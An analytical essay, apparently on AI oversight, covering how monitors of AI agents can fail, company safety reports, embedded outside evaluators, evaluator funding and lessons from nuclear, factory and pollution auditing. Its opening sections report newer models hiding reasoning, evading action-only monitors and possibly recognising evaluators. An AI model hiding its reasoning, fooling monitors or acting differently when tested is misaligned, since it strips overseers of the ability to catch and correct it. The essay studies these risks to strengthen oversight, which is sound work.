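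A monitor's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its judgment. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured answers with labels such as "expert" or "recent", but their written reasons rarely or never mentioned the labels.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

A monitor can also become less effective because the models it watches have changed. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor and colleagues asked developers to track and report such changes. The institute then tracked them in its own tests of new models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

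AISI found that newer models can generally do more without writing down their reasoning, and have more control over what they do write. In simulated tests where a monitor saw only their actions, they also got past it more often than older models did. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind and OpenAI found similar declines in their own models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models become more intelligent.

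Evidence that a monitor works can therefore go out of date quickly. OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and called this "good news" for monitoring. That was a reasonable conclusion about those models, but an overseer who still relied on it would be extending her trust in old models to new ones, which Lee and See warned against.

### Who checks the monitor?

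A user who stops reading an agent's commands because a monitor reads them is now trusting the monitor instead of the agent. That trust may be justified, but a long run of sessions without apparent trouble is weak evidence for it. The monitor may work well, the agent may have done nothing dangerous, or the agent may have done something dangerous that neither the user nor the monitor noticed.

Even someone with access to all the alarms could miss a serious decline in how many harmful actions the monitor catches. Suppose a new version of the agent is harder to monitor, and the monitor now catches five harmful actions in every million actions instead of nine. It will raise about 1,005 alarms instead of 1,009. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 from one batch of a million actions to the next, so a drop of four would not be noticeable in the total.

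To detect the decline, someone has to test the monitor on actions already known to be harmful, which is the idea behind seeded faults. AISI did something similar when it compared the verdicts of a monitor for detecting models that cheat on its tests with cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. It describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Like Anthropic's 52 actions, cases that people find by hand leave out whatever both people and monitors overlook. Seeded faults avoid this only if the people who design them can imagine what a monitor would miss.

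A second AI monitor could check the first, but it would help only insofar as it missed different things, and someone would then have to check the second. People therefore have to do some of the checking themselves. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But if the monitor has handled everything else, these users will have had little recent practice, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

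The developer usually knows far more about what the monitor misses than its users do. Anthropic built both the agent and the classifier, commissioned the outside tests and published the results. Anthropic had not seen Apollo's attacks, which limited its ability to tune the classifier to the test, but the test covered only one version over two weeks. Users would have a better reason to rely on the monitor if an outside evaluator repeated such tests on each new model and could publish the miss rate without the company's permission.

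## How much do the overseers of AI companies depend on the companies' own reports?

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on background information such as METR's own earlier findings. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days to run a few tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

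Even if Anthropic hid nothing, METR had little chance of noticing that one of the 212 scores had come from a badly designed test, if one had, and a reader who took METR's summary as independent confirmation had even less chance.

### How a safety claim reaches an outsider

A safety claim usually starts with internal tests. The company decides what to test, which version of the model to use and when to stop. It then writes a report, choosing which results to include and how to describe them. An outside reviewer may check part of the report, on terms agreed with the company. Directors, regulators and the public see the report last, and the public often sees only a version from which the company has removed confidential material. An early mistake can go unnoticed at every stage unless someone goes back to the original evidence.

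Anthropic disclosed a mistake of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to one commentary on the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. It also raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Like the hypothetical company that reported its broken filter, Anthropic was candid and told overseers something useful, but anyone who had relied on its earlier assessment had relied on an honest mistake.

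A company can also give the wrong impression with a true statement. In the public version of the same report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Someone who saw only this version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, which METR could read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

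### What outside reviewers get to see

Reviewers' access varies a good deal, even at the same company. METR (2026) received some non-public material for its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued in that section that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey with coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

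*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR had much more to work with when it studied the pace of research at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

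OpenAI has agreed to a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starting in early December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

| Assessment | Main evidence | Time | Company's control over publication |
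|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic and a few tests by METR | Ten business days of access to the model | Could edit the text |
| METR on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report | A fairly light review, with no stated length | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on the pace of research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and did |
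| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

A veto can distort what the public learns even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies veto two of those three. Readers see eight reviews, one of them unfavourable. If the evaluators can't announce the vetoes, readers will think about 13% of reviews are unfavourable when the true figure is 30%. Anthropic allowed the misalignment review to appear, which is reassuring about that review but isn't evidence of how often companies block others.

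Redactions are easier to detect, because evaluators can often say that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be right. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion. Outsiders now depend more on METR's judgement and less on Anthropic's.

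A company's directors may see more than the public does. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz wrote that month in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one, and that it should at least do so next time.

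The company may also influence when outsiders hear about a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means the public will tend to hear about problems after the company can say it has solved them.

### State laws and the White House Accord

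State laws now require some of this reporting, which gives regulators more information, but the companies still write the reports. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and manage serious risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

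Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

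Until then, the main national arrangement in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. In December, they agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

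Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve and meet the first deadline before its auditor had examined anything. A company must also appoint its auditor a month before it must have its minimum standards in place, and those standards are its own, so in January some auditors may have little except promises to audit against.

### The four assurance levels

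*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit has established. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The proposal describes this level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also examines the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. AAL-3 is not yet feasible, and neither is AAL-4, which is meant to rule out serious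 deception.

METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic seems to fall between the first two levels, because METR had interviews and internal data but studied only one kind of risk. The assessment of Mythos 5.1, which rested mostly on Anthropic's answers, looks like AAL-1.

This limits how much trust a series of favourable audits can justify. A company that can deceive an AAL-1 auditor once can probably do so every year, so ten favourable AAL-1 audits may justify little more trust than three. An overseer who wants more confidence would do better to pay for one audit at a higher level.

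Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise, a regulator could keep citing a favourable audit of a model the company has since replaced.

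Tests shortly before release also miss earlier dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model. By then the company might have been using earlier versions internally for months. The model might also have learned to recognise tests, or the danger might lie in the company's procedures, for example if its monitoring doesn't cover every use of the model. According to Apollo, testing final versions could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

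Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would get more business if its recommendations were adopted. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their assessment of current practice is easier to believe because it is unflattering to their own work.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to depend less on companies' reports because they can look at the systems and ask the staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outsiders access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company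 computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the headline.

More than 100 researchers and others soon signed an open letter on what such arrangements would need to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. First, evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Second, companies should embed several organisations and let them report disagreements. Third, evaluators should be able to speak to the board without the company filtering what they say, and to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only interests such as intellectual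 property, privacy and security. Fourth, companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would continue after such conclusions. Fifth, evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks.

OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions. In November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. METR may set its own priorities within one large training run.

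The pilot falls short on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement would presumably discourage employees from reporting anything that would embarrass the company.

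OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the company credit for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason to confirm facts it would prefer to keep quiet, but the public would still not learn what those facts were if it refused.

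Outside inquiries into an incident can get closer to the original evidence. METR had access to about 1,300 records of OpenAI agents' work for its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. But such inquiries still need the company's help. According to NPR, Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack, and he was one of three safety employees the company later fired. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

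More access brings evaluators closer to the people they assess. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people most of all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that embedded auditors will go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it hard to criticise the company. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

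Both concerns seem right. Contact with engineers lets an evaluator learn which test they don't trust, but it also makes her like them. Arthur Andersen's auditors were similarly close to Enron's staff. Rotating evaluators might reduce the problem, but a new evaluator would need time to learn whom to ask.

Even an evaluator with an employee's access can't assume that the model will respond to her as it would to any other user. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an evaluator may not be able to tell when a model has recognised her.

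### Who funds the evaluators?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of these evaluators aren't independent to begin with. He examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

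After that post appeared, people involved with the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. He was not persuaded, and in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* he points out that the standard's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses people who have recently left the company or are about to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

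Bak-Coleman's most telling example comes from METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the standard's employment question was "No", which was accurate. METR did disclose the job talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the standard's question didn't require them.

Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds a stake, a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar the arrangement. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges. The stake might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, but a reader would want to know about it either way.

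The evaluators defend themselves mainly by disclosing their funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated shortly before Bak-Coleman's posts, reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and has carried out no paid evaluations. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and says it will disclose relevant funding alongside its findings.

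These figures are more informative than most organisations' assurances of independence, but they are also uncomfortable, because Transluce would lose nearly a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving. They could stop without being asked, for example because they thought a report was unfair. But donors may want an evaluator to be strict, even with their own employer. Neither Transluce's figures nor Bak-Coleman's network of connections can show whether a donation has ever changed a finding.

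The 38% also leaves out some of the money that worries Bak-Coleman. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift, so the figure excludes gifts from former employees who still own shares, and from investors and the charities they fund. A broader definition might produce a higher share, though we can't tell how much higher.

Disclosure does little to reduce an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much to show it next time. An evaluator in that position could soften its criticism to keep its access, even if it doesn't trust the company, and an outsider might mistake this for complacency. Proposals to have someone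 other than the company choose and pay auditors are meant to address this problem.

### Have these overseers relaxed?

To show that good reports had made an AI company's overseer complacent, researchers would need to find that overseer checking less in successive reviews without good reason. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest example here, but they don't fit that pattern. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate, and by the autumn it was checking much more, with staff inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

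This is only weak evidence that METR would resist complacency. METR hadn't had the run of good reports that might lead an overseer to relax, because it had found serious faults in the February report. Anthropic also decides how much METR can check, so the increase reflects Anthropic's willingness to be examined as well as METR's vigilance. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they agreed to the lighter review of the misalignment section before Anthropic offered more access, so that review isn't a sign of complacency.

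Other overseers don't seem especially trusting. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. States have passed new laws, and the forum's open letter now has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance*. But suspicion doesn't necessarily make overseers vigilant, since a legislator can distrust every AI company without ever examining a test log. Most critics of OpenAI's pilot also have less access than the evaluators they worry about. Much of their concern followed a conspicuous failure, so it doesn't show how overseers behave after a long quiet period.

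The Long-Term Benefit Trust's decision not to request a review in August may reflect trust in Anthropic's reports. But the trustees may have thought METR's work was enough, or may just not have got as far as requesting one yet. Embedded evaluators will show more about whether trust weakens oversight, since they will have a growing record to rely on and colleagues they may come to like. The first started work only in the second half of 2026, so any decline in their checking would probably not show until they had written several reports.

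## Do rotation, independent payment and surprise inspection keep inspectors strict?

Evaluators embedded in an AI company might grow too close to its staff. The US nuclear regulator, NRC, has long had the same worry about its resident inspectors, who work at one plant and live nearby. From 1997 to September 2025, NRC let them stay at a plant for no more than seven years. NRC set this limit to keep inspectors objective, according to its Office of the Inspector General (NRC OIG, 2025).

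The limit is now ten years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to "the continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions". Hanson (2025), a commissioner who approved it, noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit made the posts hard to fill because inspectors had to relocate at least every seven years. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a promotion at the same plant doesn't restart the ten years. Inspectors shouldn't normally return to a former plant, and a manager can make an exception only after they have spent at least four years elsewhere.

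NRC relaxed the limit because it was short of inspectors, not because it had evidence that seven years was too cautious. Its staff thought that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. Those safeguards presumably include the ones in NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, which requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers must also try to watch each inspector at work once a year and check, among other things, whether she independently verifies what plant staff tell her.

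Managers also ask the plant's staff for feedback. NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, and this feedback is much better at revealing antagonism, since staff will complain about a hostile inspector but have no reason to complain about a lenient one. The other safeguards can lapse too. NRC gave itself a red rating, its worst, for inspectors' "objectivity through diverse experience" in 2025, the year it extended the limit. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) attributes the rating to the government shutdown and expects it to recover.

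The commissioners told staff to assess how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not whether inspectors become more lenient in their eighth, ninth and tenth years. NRC could study this by comparing what long-serving residents and visiting inspectors find at the same plants.

### Do returning auditors find less?

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) made a similar comparison for factories that supply international brands. It analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one auditor had visited the factory before.

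The researchers compared audits of the same factory and accounted for factories tending to improve between audits. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories where it expected few violations. Returning auditors could still have recorded fewer violations because new auditors were fussier, rather than because returning ones missed more. But all auditors used a standard checklist with items such as locked exits, which left less room for fussiness.

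The effect is small, and a less skilled replacement could easily cancel it. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional training course that their best-trained member had taken, so replacing that member with someone who had taken two fewer courses would erase nearly all of the gain. Experience mattered too. By the paper's estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had been with the company for three years recorded about 5% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had been there for two. Managers at several auditing companies pointed out that returning auditors can work faster because they know the site.

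A nuclear plant presumably takes much longer to learn than a clothing factory, so NRC probably loses more by rotating inspectors. When the commissioners considered the length of postings in 1997, they asked staff to weigh objectivity against continuity of expertise. According to NRC (1997), resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and the share leaving the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. A strict limit on postings can make this worse if experienced inspectors resign when they have to move. The regulator then loses their knowledge of reactors in general as well as their knowledge of one plant.

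Financial regulators can choose how much knowledge of a company is lost when its auditors rotate. The United States requires the lead partner on an audit to hand over after five years, while the European Union requires companies to change audit firms. A new partner has no friendship with the managers and can use the firm's files, but the firm still has the same fee to protect, and she may be reluctant to say that her colleagues missed something. A new firm has no past mistakes to defend, but it may miss things while it learns the business from the beginning.

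Aschauer and colleagues, whose survey linked auditors' trust to their scepticism, oppose compulsory rotation. The American Accounting Association's *Omnibus survey of auditors and their clients raises doubts about the value* (2017) reports that they found no significant relation between an auditor's scepticism and how long the client had worked with the partner or the firm. Many of these relationships were long, with an overall average of about eight years for partners and eleven for firms. But the clients rated the auditors' scepticism, and an auditor who became stricter than the client liked might have lost the job before the survey.

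The factory study is better evidence because it counts what auditors reported. It suggests that familiarity makes auditors slightly less strict, though perhaps not enough to justify losing a very good one. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested something close to the outside reviews that Aschauer and colleagues prefer, along with changes to how auditors got work and were paid.

### Auditors who couldn't afford to measure

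Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. The system already had rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator also had to recertify each audit team every two years.

The audit system still worked badly. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and hardly used them.

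For two years, the researchers and the regulator tried a different system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and a modest profit. A separate technical agency then visited some plants without notice, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a re-check. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

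Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced such false readings by 80%, and auditors reported pollution levels that were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

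Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audit, an independent survey found that plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

We can't tell how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors may have become more honest because the plant could no longer dismiss them, because they could now afford to take the measurements, or because they feared a re-check. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment. To separate the effects, they would have had to give different plants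 different combinations of changes. A government that copied only the central payment, which may be the easiest part, couldn't count on the same results.

The experiment is also mainly about auditors with a reason to lie, rather than auditors who trust a plant too much. But a re-check can expose both. If pollution has risen since last season, an auditor who trusts the plant and copies last season's figure will be wrong, just like one who made up a figure to please the plant.

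Short and colleagues found that who paid had a much smaller effect. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. The two results measure different things, but the gap may be partly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had less power to seek out a lenient auditor even when it paid.

### Who should choose an AI company's auditor?

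Several American proposals would give AI companies that power. In this model, the government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, called independent verification organisations, which compete to certify AI companies. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. California's failed bill SB 813 would have let companies earn protection from liability by meeting a private organisation's standards.

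Companies would typically choose and pay their own verifiers in these schemes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, argues that this would give verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. Gujarat's old system shows this danger. Auditors there competed for the plants' business, which pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. Competition among AI verifiers could have the same effect, although supporters of private verification hope it will keep verifiers up to date.

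Each of the changes in Gujarat has a possible equivalent for AI:

| Change in Gujarat | How it may have helped | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant couldn't replace a strict auditor | A public body picks from a list of qualified evaluators |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The auditor could afford to measure and didn't depend on the plant for payment | Companies pay into a fund that pays the evaluators |
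| Unannounced re-checks | A false reading was likelier to come to light | Another team reruns some of the tests |
| Pay for accuracy | Careful work earned more | Evaluators earn more if the reruns agree with their results |

The re-checks depended on the fact that two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar pollution readings. But competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether an AI model would deceive its users. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might choose conventional tests over ones that could reveal something new. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit routine tests with a clear score better than open-ended investigation.

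The case for letting companies choose their own evaluators is reasonable, and it rests on expertise, speed and access. A company knows which evaluators understand its systems, and it can sign a contract while a public body is still drawing up a list. It may also show more to people it already trusts, whereas an evaluator sent by a regulator and distrusted by the company might get only what the law requires.

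The argument from expertise justifies restricting the list to qualified people, but the company doesn't need to choose among them. Gujarat randomly assigned auditors whom the regulator had already certified. Random assignment would be harder for AI because there are few qualified evaluators. Even of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, only one or two might have no conflict of interest for a particular kind of test. The argument from access is strongest while access is voluntary. A law that assigns evaluators could also specify what they must be allowed to see, though passing it would probably take longer than signing a contract.

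A compromise would let a company object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator, but not propose the replacement. Brundage and colleagues don't go quite that far, but they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Finally, they recommend a body modelled on the US audit regulator, which would inspect AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This proposal is the closest to Gujarat's re-checks, provided the body repeats some of the audit work and doesn't only read the files.

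Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for private verification, thinks verifiers should test more than a company's promises. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article, a Fathom staff member compares verification to an independent crash test. The comparison works only if the carmaker can't choose an easier test. Fathom accepts in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only government can set minimum requirements for everyone, and those requirements could include how companies get their verifiers.

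AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a company's safety has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to be strict even though the company is its customer. The Institute for Law and AI argues that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains directly from any further reduction in risk, so it has a reason to monitor its customers.

Insurers may have a reason to check on AI companies but no way to do it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such claims. An insurer without access would have to rely on the company's own reports, like everyone else. It also can't lose more than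 its capital, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster is just large enough to bankrupt it or ten times worse.

### A minimum that a good record can't reduce

A firm can relax if it knows an auditor won't come, however honest she is. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum chance of inspection for every firm, whatever its record. Suppose the regulator draws lots every quarter, giving each firm a 20% chance of inspection. A firm then has an 80% chance of avoiding inspection in any one quarter, and a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of avoiding it for eight quarters in a row.

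A firm with ten clean years has the same 17% chance of inspection each quarter as a new one, and a firm inspected last week could be inspected again next quarter. If a good record could reduce the rate to 5% a quarter, a firm would have a 66% chance of going two years without an inspection.

A firm can also escape because inspectors miss violations. If each inspection finds a violation only 30% of the time, as in the evaluator's case, a firm that violates the rules throughout has a 6% chance of being caught each quarter and a 61% chance of going two years undetected. The regulator would need to inspect more often or more thoroughly to have the same effect. Gujarat's auditors were much less likely to escape, because each could have many plants. An auditor who sent in false readings for ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, would have only an 11% chance of avoiding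 any re-check.

The NRC sets a minimum of this kind, though it doesn't draw lots. Every operating reactor gets a baseline programme of inspections, and plants with worse results get more. A plant can get a one-off reduction by hosting a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not by having a good record. The NRC then cuts certain inspections by 25% or 50%, but only in areas the team has inspected.

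A good record can still lower the minimum amount of inspection for every plant. In March 2026, NRC's commissioners voted for a leaner programme, citing 25 years of safe operation. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total cut in baseline inspection hours at 38%, including changes from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections. According to NRC staff, one of the changes was to tell inspectors to examine the minimum number of items in each area instead of the usual, higher number.

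The reduction may be sensible. NRC also cites better technology and instructions from Congress and the president, and its staff considered what each type of inspection had found and how risky it would be to drop it. But as in the inspection game, an inspection may find little because plants behave well when they expect it, so finding little doesn't show that the inspection is unnecessary. NRC could have phased in the reduction at randomly chosen plants and compared them with the rest, but cutting inspections at every plant at once leaves no comparison group.

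### Does surprise help?

The NRC also requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site during nights, weekends and holidays, and tells inspectors to avoid a predictable schedule. Fifty hours is less than 1% of those off-hours, so inspectors will almost certainly miss a crew that cuts corners on a single night, but they have a fair chance of noticing one that does so every night.

The evidence that surprise makes inspections more effective is weak. In the factory study, unannounced audits found on average only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, which gave suppliers several weeks to prepare. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Perhaps factories can't fix much in a few weeks, or perhaps they always hide some violations, such as falsified pay records. The re-checks in Gujarat were also unannounced, but the experiment didn't include announced ones for comparison.

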